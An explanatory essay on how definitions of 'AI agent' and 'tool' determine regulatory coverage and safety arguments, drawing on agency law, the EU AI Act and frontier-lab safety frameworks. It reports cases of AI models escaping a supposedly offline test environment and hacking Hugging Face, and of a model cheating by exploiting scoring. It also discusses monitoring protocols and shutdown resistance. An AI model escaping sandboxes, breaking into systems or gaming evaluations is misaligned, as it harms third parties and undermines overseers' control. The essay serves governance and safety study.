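# How the definition of "agent" shapes AI safety claims and the reach of regulation

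## What a definition decides, and who applies it

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, choosing the intermediate steps itself with limited human direction. Such systems now book travel, write and run code, answer customers and process invoices. Legislators, standards bodies and AI companies have written rules that cover only some of these systems, and the wording of a definition usually determines which. Depending on that wording, one developer may have to assess risks, arrange human oversight and write technical documentation before selling a system, while the developer of a very similar system may only have to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Cars and weapons raise the same problem, since a great deal can depend on whether a car has "driver assistance" or "automated driving", and on whether a weapon counts as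 autonomous.

### AI agents and legal agents

Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text that takes in text and produces text. By itself, such a model can write an itinerary but cannot buy the ticket. Riedl and Desai (2025) note in *AI Agents and the Law* that this reduces the harm a model can do, because a person has to read the output and act on it.

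Developers turn the model into an agent by adding tools and a loop. The tools connect it to other software, such as a web browser, a customer database or a payment service. In the loop, the model's output names an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. This repeats until the system reaches its goal or hits a limit. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes how Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries and book flights. With an agent, a person does less, or nothing, between the model's output and its effect. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that a chatbot that writes malicious code usually does harm only when a user runs the code. An agent, by contrast, can break into a website directly.

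Lawyers have used the word "agent" for much longer, and with a different meaning. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of the American common law on the subject, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent's acts can legally bind the principal, and an agent who exceeds their authority can be liable for doing so. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal tells an agent to send a document overnight for no more than $100. If the agent spends $150 and had no authority to spend the extra $50, the agent owes that amount.

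Software cannot owe anyone money, and it has not consented to anything. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) describe a computer agent as an instrument that adds to what its user can do, whereas a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality, which is the ability to hold rights and duties.

A comment in the *Restatement* classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt finds an apparent consensus, with some qualifications, that AI agents cannot be legal agents. The *Restatement* limits its position with the words "at present", which suggests that advances in technology could lead to a different rule. It cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholars who had argued the opposite. One of them argued that a principal who uses a computer just as it would use a human agent should get the same legal treatment. Other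 scholars agree with the *Restatement* because, they argue, the resulting relationship would no longer be recognisable as one of principal and agent. Kolt mentions a possible compromise, in which the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. For now, an AI agent can act for someone in the everyday sense without being a legal agent.

### The parts of a scope trigger

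Few laws regulate "agents" by that name. The European Union's AI Act does not define the term, a deliberate choice according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, does define it, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026). Laws instead rely on a scope trigger, the condition that brings a system under a set of duties. A scope trigger has five parts: the property it tests, the threshold, who classifies the system, when they classify it, and what follows from the classification.

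The property can be almost anything about a system. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, sorts the candidates by whether they concern how developers made the system, what people use it for, or what it can do. A criterion is label-based if it depends on a category or a name, and function-based if it depends on what the system does, can access or can affect.

A definition's threshold sets how much of a property a system needs to count as an agent. The index that Staufer and colleagues compiled is a research catalogue with no legal force, but its thresholds are unusually explicit. A system must meet all four conditions: have at least intermediate autonomy, pursue complex goals, act on its environment and handle a range of tasks. The index makes two of these concrete by requiring that the system reliably manage at least three tool calls on its own, and that it have write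 access to a computer and be able to choose its tools. Together with tests of impact and public availability, these criteria cut 95 candidates to 30. They suit a catalogue of prominent products, but as a safety rule they would leave gaps, since a harmful payment may take only one tool call.

Who applies the test matters as much as its wording. Outside researchers classified the systems in the index and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. In law, the regulated company often classifies its own system first (self-classification). Whether the AI Act treats a system as "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties, depends in many cases on the intended purpose that its provider states. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), it is unsettled whether that statement is enough to keep an agent out of the category, or whether authorities may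 look at how people actually use it. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 lean towards the second view for general-purpose systems. Under these guidelines, a disclaimer in the terms of service would not keep a system out of the category if the provider's own materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

A company can classify a system at the design stage, when it goes on sale, or while it is in use. Early classification gives developers certainty, but the facts needed to classify an agent often aren't known until later. Nannini and colleagues note that a company selling a general platform for building agents cannot know at design time whether a customer will use it to sort meeting notes or job applicants.

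The Act also treats those two uses very differently. An agent that screens CVs is classed as high-risk, so it must undergo a conformity assessment and meet requirements on matters such as risk management and human oversight. An agent that summarises meeting notes triggers only transparency duties, although its architecture may be identical. In other areas of law, the classification changes who pays for harm. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for American-style tort law, leaves cases of "pure tool use" under the ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings. Where user and system plan together, it would instead apply the control test that courts use for independent contractors.

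### Definitions that catch too much or too little

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not pose the risk the rule aims at, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Schuett finds both faults in general definitions of AI. A definition based on achieving goals covers a program that plays board games, which hardly needs regulating. Read strictly, it also excludes a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goal.

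*An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) criticised the first draft of the AI Act for defining AI too broadly, because AI overlaps with statistics and signal processing, and nobody had tried to regulate signal processing across all its uses. Schuett, in a revised version of his paper, was less critical of the same draft. He called the term "AI" an "empty shell" and said the real limits were in the annexes, which listed technical approaches and high-risk applications. His view seems right about the heaviest duties, because a broad definition does little harm if a later condition excludes most of the systems it covers.

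Under Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Nannini and colleagues note that critics call this threshold both over- and under-inclusive. It can cover modifications that use a lot of computation but leave the risk unchanged, and miss smaller ones that change the risk considerably.

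Function-based criteria usually track risk better than labels do, but they can also group together systems with different risks. Schuett compares two virtual assistants, one that reminds its user of friends' birthdays and one that can buy things. They share a label, but their need for consumer protection differs. However, a test of physical capability would put an industrial robot and a vending machine in the same class. Schuett therefore recommends combining several elements, such as a use and a technique.

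Both the regulated company and the regulator have reasons to shift the boundary of a definition. Regulatory duties cost a company money, while rewording a product description costs very little. Some narrowing of a product's scope is proper. Nannini and colleagues advise platform companies that do not want high-risk duties to exclude employment, credit and healthcare uses by contract and by technical means. Such an exclusion removes the risk as well as the paperwork if it actually blocks those uses, but a disclaimer alone removes at most the paperwork. Marketing can give companies the opposite incentive. Desai and Riedl describe an industry that presents agents as the way to earn back its investment in generative AI, so a vendor can have a reason to call its product an "agent" when talking to customers and a "tool" when talking to regulators.

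Regulators also have reasons to favour both broad and narrow definitions. Writing a rule broadly, or reading it broadly afterwards, helps it cover the harmful systems it is meant to address. But EU law requires rules to be proportionate and clear enough for people to know their obligations, and courts can strike down rules that are not. Someone must also supervise each additional system, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that governments struggle to pay for the expertise that agents require. A regulator short of staff may well prefer a narrow reading, at least until there is an accident involving a system just outside it.

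### One refund system, four tests

An invented example shows how much the choice of property matters. A retailer runs software that reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders and proposes refunds of up to $200. An employee sees the amount with a one-line reason and clicks "approve", and the software pays the customer. The retailer calls the product a "refund assistant". Four imaginary rules, each with a different trigger, would treat it as follows.

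| The rule applies if... | Answer for the refund system | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| its maker or owner calls it an agent | The retailer calls it an assistant | No |
| it acts without approval | Every payment waits for a click | No |
| no human meaningfully decides | Depends on what the employee does before clicking | Uncertain |
| it can move money | It pays up to $200 at a time | Yes |

The first test depends on the label, so the retailer can change the result just by renaming the product. The second depends on a function, but a very narrow one. The system is covered if the retailer lets it pay refunds under $20 without a click, and it stops being covered if the retailer requires the click again, whether or not anybody reads the complaints.

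An inspector would have to visit the office to apply the third test. Suppose one employee approves 300 refunds an hour, or one every 12 seconds, and has never refused one. That is nominal approval, human sign-off that in practice does not change the system's output. A colleague handles 30 an hour, opens the customer's file and can refuse the refund or change the amount without asking a manager. Her review is much closer to meaningful human involvement, which requires the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. Because both employees use the same software and the same button, the third test is the hardest to apply before the system goes into use, though it comes nearest to what many people care about.

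The fourth test is easy to apply because anyone with access to the payment settings can check it, and the result is the same however fast the employee clicks. But it would also cover a payroll script that pays fixed monthly salaries and makes no choices, which is too broad if the rule is meant to address the risks of autonomous choice.

The law need not follow any of the four. Nannini and colleagues list a customer-service agent that processes refunds among their common cases. EU law subjects it to transparency duties and data protection rules, and treats it as high-risk if the company integrates it into decisions on credit or insurance. The field of use, which is not in the table, determines whether the agent is high-risk. Researchers have proposed better tests of what a system does and numerical scales of agency, but any of them would still need a threshold and someone to apply it.

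### A claim about safety or a trigger for duties

People classify AI systems for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to make a claim about safety. A developer who says that a system is only a tool predicts that it will not do harm unless a person acts on its output, and evidence about the system and its users can refute that prediction. The other purpose is to decide whether legal duties apply. A legislature can define the category as it likes, and whether a system is covered depends on the law's text and how it is interpreted. Legal coverage therefore doesn't establish whether a system is dangerous. In the refund office, the click keeps the software outside the second rule, but it is not evidence that anyone catches a wrong refund.

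The distinction also resolves some apparent disagreements. Kolt writes that AI agents are actors, not mere tools. Desai and Riedl argue that they are fundamentally software, and warn that talk of agents leads readers to attribute human capabilities to programs. Kolt hardly differs from Desai and Riedl about what the software does. Kolt describes conduct, which matters for safety, while Desai and Riedl mainly want to prevent a conclusion about legal status.

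Whether the word "agent" helps or hurts a company depends on the setting. Nannini and colleagues report that a general-purpose model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the EU's AI Office considers whether it poses systemic risk. Designation brings duties to evaluate the model, test it against attack and report incidents. Air Canada, by contrast, used the idea of agency to try to avoid liability. In 2022 its chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline refused to honour it. Desai and Riedl recount that the airline told a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, which would have left the customer with a claim against a program that owns nothing.

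## "It is only a tool" as a safety argument

"It is only a tool" can be a defence in court, and developers and researchers also use it to argue that a system is safe. The danger they have in mind is a system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend, or pursues an intended goal by harmful means. Many researchers expect that a capable system of this kind would resist shutdown and try to acquire resources, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. The argument that a tool avoids this danger has four steps, and each needs a premise.

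1. The system only gives answers. That requires its output to reach the world through a reader, and never directly through an email account, a payment service or another program.
2. A person judges each answer. That person must be able to understand it, have time to check it and actually do so.
3. Nothing happens until the person decides to act. For this to stay true, nobody may later connect the output to software that acts on it.
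4. So the dangers of goal-pursuing systems do not arise. This follows only if the system has no goal that it could serve through its answers, since a person who trusts misleading advice can do the damage instead.

No money leaves the refund office without an employee's click, but she approves a refund every 12 seconds, so the claim that a human is judging the refunds is false.

### Tool AI

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) gave the argument a precise form. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why it did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity working on the safety of superhuman AI. He objected, among other things, that the institute took for granted that such an AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best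 one. The user can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two programs that both start by calculating the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool reports A to the user, along with its likely effects and other high-scoring actions. He thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all modern software, and so could make it report A instead of executing it. Because neither of the tool's instructions is to maximise anything in the world, he expected it to make mistakes but saw no reason to expect deception.

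Some people had objected that a tool would need to act to gather data. He answered that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more. People could later let the tool skip particular reviews, one domain at a time, once experience showed that it worked as intended. That is sensible engineering, but it also means that a tool can gain autonomy gradually, with no obvious point when its owner should stop calling it a tool.

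Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year that a tool might turn out to be the best design but was not obviously safe. He mainly objected to the harmless-sounding instruction to report the result, because people cannot check some results. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a search tree of billions of possible move sequences, and nobody can tell by reading a DNA sequence that its protein will cure cancer. Designers would therefore want explanations that people can follow. To produce them, the system would need a model of its user and a criterion for choosing what to say, so it would in effect be optimising what the user comes to believe.

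Yudkowsky repeated a reader's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that he will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and takes his own life. His death eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

He also disputed that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Cars adjust their fuel mix without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because human advice would be too burdensome or add too little. But he admitted that he could not yet say precisely what people gain by approving a machine's suggestions. This is a large gap in both sides' arguments, since human approval is supposed to provide most of the safety.

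Large language models have confirmed part of each position. Karnofsky was right that a very general system can run without any instructions to carry out its answers. But he pictured a calculation that programmers could read and separate out, whereas a language model's answers come from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights may also contain something like a goal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed. Developers usually make it goal-directed afterwards, through training on instructions and through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model towards answers that people rate highly. Such a system may only produce text, but its training rewarded that text for its effect on a reader.

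### Services and the pressure to automate

A tool in Karnofsky's sense is safe because a person decides whether to act on its answer. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) relied more on the limits of the task. He described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, including the development of new services. Agents built for particular jobs would be one class of product in this collection, and a single agent with open-ended goals would not be necessary.

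Drexler's main example was translation. A translation system takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. Deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry might improve the result. Drexler argued that optimising the system for both quality and efficiency would direct all of that knowledge at the translation, so great knowledge would not by itself produce strategic behaviour. He concluded that general-purpose agents would add no unique value, though he acknowledged that AI services could help people build dangerous agents.

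*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a retrospective written more than four years later, criticises him for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. This matters for safety because a general model used for translation can also write code or plan a purchase, whereas a model trained from scratch to translate can do little else. The limits of a translation service built on a general model therefore depend on the software around the model.

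The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that tools tend to become agents because agents perform better and make more money. Having a person approve each step slows the work and costs money, while a system that chooses its own next step can also look up or test whatever would improve its answer. By 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the leading AI companies were concentrating on generalist agents, as Branwen's argument would predict. Drexler may be right that society could get the same benefits from bounded services, but a company deciding whether to remove the approval step compares its own costs and profits. Even a company that isn't reckless might automate the review to save a salary.

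### The same weights in different software

Suppose a small firm uses a language model to help with its bills. A clerk pastes in 40 invoices and asks which ones to pay this week. She reads the model's list, questions two items and makes the payments herself. The firm then adds four pieces of ordinary software without retraining the model.

| The firm adds... | What the system can now do | What the tool argument loses |
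|---|---|---|
| a loop | Use each answer as part of the next question, through dozens of steps | The clerk judges the final result, not each answer |
| memory | Keep notes and unfinished tasks overnight | The work no longer ends with her question |
| tool access | Read the inbox and search the accounts | The model's output triggers actions before anyone reads it |
| credentials | Log in to the bank and pay | Money moves without her decision |

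She can now write, "Pay what is due and keep at least €10,000 in the account." The software checks the inbox each morning, asks a supplier for more time and pays the other bills. It may also pay a fraudulent invoice that she might have noticed before. Yet the model's weights are the same, so any safety test results for the model alone are the same too.

Bengio and colleagues warn that their own non-agentic design could be converted in the same way. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal and have other software carry out the answers. If the software also included new observations in each question, the system could keep track of its situation. The conversion also works in reverse. If the firm revokes the bank login, the system can no longer pay anyone. The weights still matter, because a model that plans badly will make a poor agent in any loop. But whether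 the bill-paying system is a tool depends on how the firm has set it up at the time.

### Isolation as a claim to check

Developers can also be wrong about what their own system can reach. Suppose a developer tests AI agents on cybersecurity tasks and believes it has cut them off from the internet, but one permitted server, which supplies software packages, still passes requests to the outside. An agent trying to complete its task could find that route and break into another company's computers. The developer might learn of the break-in only when that company complained.

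Nobody had called these systems tools, so the incident is not evidence that a question-answering system would behave the same way. It does show that "it cannot act on the world" is a claim about configuration, and that a capable developer can get the configuration wrong. A company that describes its assistant as read-only, or cut off from the internet, is also making a claim about configuration, which somebody has to check on the running system.

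### Scientist AI

Karnofsky's argument relied on leaving out the instruction to execute. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, wants to go further and train a system without goals. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most losses of control. Their 2025 proposal, Scientist AI, keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and restricts the system's actions to stating probabilities.

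The design combines a world model with an inference machine. The world model generates theories that could explain a body of data and gives more weight to short theories that fit the data well. The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y and estimates the probability of Y given X, averaged over the theories. Nearly every question has only one correct probability, so the system has no room to vary its answer to bring about a preferred result. The exception is a contradictory question. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X, so if X is impossible, this becomes zero divided by zero and any number would satisfy the training objective. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to detect and reject such questions.

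The system is trained on a fixed data set, and what happens after it answers does not feed back into training. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next. It treats a sentence in the data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not that it is true. A theory containing a hidden agenda would be longer than one without it, and each additional bit of description halves a theory's initial probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The paper argues that hidden agendas are unlikely for this reason but calls for more research.

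They also address the possibility that an answer can influence events through its readers. A published election forecast may change the vote, and if two different forecasts would each come true once published, choosing between them means choosing the result. To avoid this, they propose asking the system what would happen if its answer had no effect. They concede that asking for plans of action could bring back some of the dangers of agents.

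*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops part of this into a formal argument. "Disinterested" means that training gives the predictor no stake in the consequences of its predictions. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted risk of harm, compared with not answering, by more than a set threshold. The guardrail measures this increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If answering raised the risk from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

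The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get past the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that such predictors are extremely rare among possible ones, and that nothing in the training searches for them. The safety argument therefore depends heavily on whether the assumptions hold for a real neural network. The paper specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but gives no complete algorithm for it. In July 2026, LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia that it called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

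LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the proof does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agentic systems that people build on the predictor. LawZero is researching agentic extensions, so the objection that somebody will add a loop to the predictor applies to its own plans.

Defenders can reasonably reply that even if people will build agents, it still matters where the agents' goals come from. An ordinary AI agent may combine the task its user sets with tendencies it picked up in training, which nobody chose and nobody can easily inspect. Bengio and colleagues' design puts the agency in separate code that people can read, restrict or delete, while the model inside has no goal that a dishonest answer would serve. Branwen's argument then supports building the predictor. If competition makes agents inevitable, their owners will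 need something to check the agents' proposals, and a checker with its own goals might have reasons to let a harmful proposal through.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agentic system that proposes to deploy a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and independent verification and operational controls provide further checks. This is a stronger position than "it is only a tool", because it does not depend on the system staying disconnected. However, Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so a developer would need a second frontier system, and nobody has yet shown that this kind of system works at that scale.

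### Evidence for a tool claim

An inspector of the bill-paying system would first check which accounts the software can log in to, what it can change, and which networks it can reach. A design document records what the firm intended, so the inspector also needs to test the running system by trying the connections that are supposed to be closed and comparing its activity logs with the list of permitted actions.

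Persistence needs a separate check, because a system with few permissions can still keep working on a task for weeks. The inspector would look for stored notes, scheduled jobs and anything that starts the software without a person's request, and would test whether a task ends when the clerk closes the window.

Approval records are weak evidence of how reviewers behave. If a clerk has approved every recommendation for a year, either the recommendations were all good or she was not reading them. The firm can find out by planting known errors among the recommendations. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 recommended payments are wrong and the test suggests that she catches 60% of errors. About eight wrong payments would go out with her approval. If she catches nearly all the planted errors, the test supports the claim that a person judges the answers.

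The last kind of evidence is whether the developer rewarded the model for accurate predictions, for answers that people liked or for completing tasks over many steps, which the developer can disclose. Most chatbots would fail a strict test on this evidence, since their developers trained them partly on human approval. That does not make them dangerous, but a claim that they have no harmful goals has to rest on tests of their behaviour, not on the word "tool".

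Usually no single company holds all of this evidence. The developer has the training records, while the firm that uses the model controls the permissions and employs the reviewers. The developer can therefore vouch for how it trained the model, but not for what every customer has connected to it. The firm would have to repeat the checks whenever it gives the model a login, a memory or a scheduled job.

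## Autonomy thresholds in safety frameworks and frontier AI laws

A developer can test a model before any customer connects it to anything. The largest developers publish rules for this testing, known as safety frameworks. A framework specifies a dangerous capability, a test for it, a threshold, and the safeguards a model needs once it crosses the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy, applies this scheme to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks chosen in advance, and may add expert testing or laboratory studies. A model at High needs strong information security, and protection against misuse before its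 release. At the next level, Critical, a model also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards, so it promised to halt further development at that level until it had.

OpenAI wrote the test and applies it to its own systems. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework covers any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, even one that only employees use. In doubtful cases, the advisory group decides whether a model is covered.

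### Autonomy in the wording

Two of the Critical thresholds depend on what a model can do without people. In biology, a model can qualify by completing the whole process of making a biological threat "without human intervention" once someone connects it to the right equipment. In cybersecurity, it can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or by carrying out a novel attack when given only a high-level goal. The High threshold in biology requires no autonomy, so a model that only answers questions can reach it.

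A lack of autonomy can also count in a model's favour. OpenAI lists arguments it might use to show that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, would not cause severe harm. One is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. Another is that it lacks the output channels, or the ability to persist, that the harm would require. These are the claims of the tool argument, and OpenAI needs the same evidence for them as the firm with the bill-paying system would.

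Before 2025, OpenAI's safety framework tracked "Model Autonomy" as a single category. The second version split it up. AI self-improvement kept its own thresholds because OpenAI saw a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration of AI research as a distinct and possibly irreversible risk. OpenAI moved autonomous replication and "long-range autonomy" to a list of research topics because it considered their threat models not mature enough. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. Neither ability has a High or Critical level. OpenAI may therefore have to test an agent that can work unaided for a week, but the framework does not require safeguards for that ability alone.

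Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had an autonomy threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself. The February 2025 version dropped that threshold and added others for "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, to undermine human control. Google DeepMind set its threshold for AI research at a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

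Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has also moved away from using autonomy by itself as a trigger. In October 2024 the company turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint. A model that could do software tasks taking a person two to eight hours would get more testing, but would not automatically need stronger safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, combines autonomy with access. Among other cases, it singles out systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and covertly. A system must meet all of these conditions, which makes the definition a better measure of danger than autonomy alone, since a very autonomous system with access to nothing can do little. But the same revision dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development for lack of adequate safeguards in cases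 where it has no significant lead over its competitors.

### A dispute over long-range autonomy

OpenAI's demotion of long-range autonomy had a practical effect in February 2026, when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework's safeguards for that level include protection against a misaligned model during large-scale use inside the company. The risk, according to OpenAI, is that a model able to get around sandboxing or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

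It is unclear whether that phrase describes one danger or sets a condition for the safeguard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 text, had qualified its list of misalignment safeguards for this level with "probably". OpenAI treated the phrase as a condition, arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need these safeguards because it had not shown long-range autonomy (Fortune, 2026).

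OpenAI's reading is defensible because a safeguard should address the risk listed beside it. But under this reading, the safeguard depends on a property for which OpenAI has set no threshold, and a model may have an ability it has not shown.

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke out of an environment that was supposed to be offline and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The following month, OpenAI changed what triggers monitoring. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated detectors examine the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which review the model's actions and reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot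 establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. By OpenAI's figures, monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

The new trigger is based on function and is much easier to apply than the old one, because engineers know whether a training run uses tools. It also applies earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before its release. The older framework required safeguards during development mainly for models at the Critical level.

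### When the evidence is uncertain

By contrast, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The system, released in July 2025, could browse websites, run code and complete tasks on a virtual computer.

The High threshold is about help to a novice, so the system's agentic abilities mattered only as far as they added to that help. Neither autonomy as such nor the word "agent" in the product's name was decisive. The agentic abilities could add a good deal, since the system could search and compare many sources and use specialist software on the novice's behalf. OpenAI's biological evaluations already covered the information a system provides and its ability to use relevant tools, for example to order precursor materials online.

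On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a more capable model. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws "without a person guiding each step". That is looser than "without human intervention", because a model that needs a user to approve one step in ten would still meet the first description but not the second.

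The same threshold also requires exploits "of all severity levels", a phrase that had already caused an argument. After the attack on Hugging Face, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. Another expert thought that reaching Critical might take a more severe flaw, such as one giving deep control of an operating system. On that reading, models can break into a real company with nobody directing them and still fall short of Critical.

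### How much research AI does by itself

AI that automates AI research is the kind of autonomy that developers now watch most closely, and they measure it in very different ways.

| The question | Who answers it | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much of Anthropic's AI research and development does Claude "lead"? | Anthropic, using its own models as raters | 26% in August 2026 |
| Has AI caused a sustained doubling of Anthropic's pace? | Anthropic | No |
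| Can a system do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days? | OpenAI | Yes, as of September 2026 |
| How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete half the time? | METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | 11.3, about 71 or over 270 hours |

Anthropic's two answers are compatible. If the 26% measures people's working time and Claude finished its share instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, and the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Doubling the pace would require removing half of the work or also speeding up the rest. The "lead" figure also includes work that people supervise. So a rule triggered by the share of work AI leads could apply years before one triggered by pace, or much later if AI mostly made people faster without leading anything.

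OpenAI called its milestone an "automated research intern", and its definition keeps people in charge of research priorities. The milestone is separate from the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The High threshold is an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The Critical threshold can be met either by a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or by a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If AI tripled a laboratory's pace, the laboratory would meet a threshold set at doubling but not this fivefold one.

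*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never explains how a superhuman research scientist would differ from today's systems, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It also notes that outside organisations had tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. In November 2026 OpenAI gave four outside assessors, including METR, deep access to its models and internal systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their work concerns alignment, monitoring and training, so OpenAI apparently still decides alone whether its models have reached the self-improvement threshold.

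The problem of definition remains even when an outside assessor such as METR measures a model. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, for example by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and its estimated horizon is lower if those runs count as failures than if they count as successes. METR gave three estimates and called none of them robust. If a law applied to any model with a horizon above 40 hours, a working week, the lowest estimate would leave GPT-5.6 Sol out and the other two would bring it in.

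Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, have since proposed that the industry agree on shared thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they want to base these on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that its values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Presumably, they also wouldn't reflect what a model can do once it runs in a loop, has a memory or can log in to accounts.

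### Size as the trigger in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, uses training compute rather than these measurements to determine who is covered. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains. The count includes later fine-tuning. All such developers must publish a transparency report on their models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

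Autonomy appears in the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines what the framework has to address. The risk must be that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In the enacted wording, as reproduced by the National Law Review, one kind of incident involves a model "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision". That conduct must be a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it. The definition also covers a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or evades the control of its developer or user.

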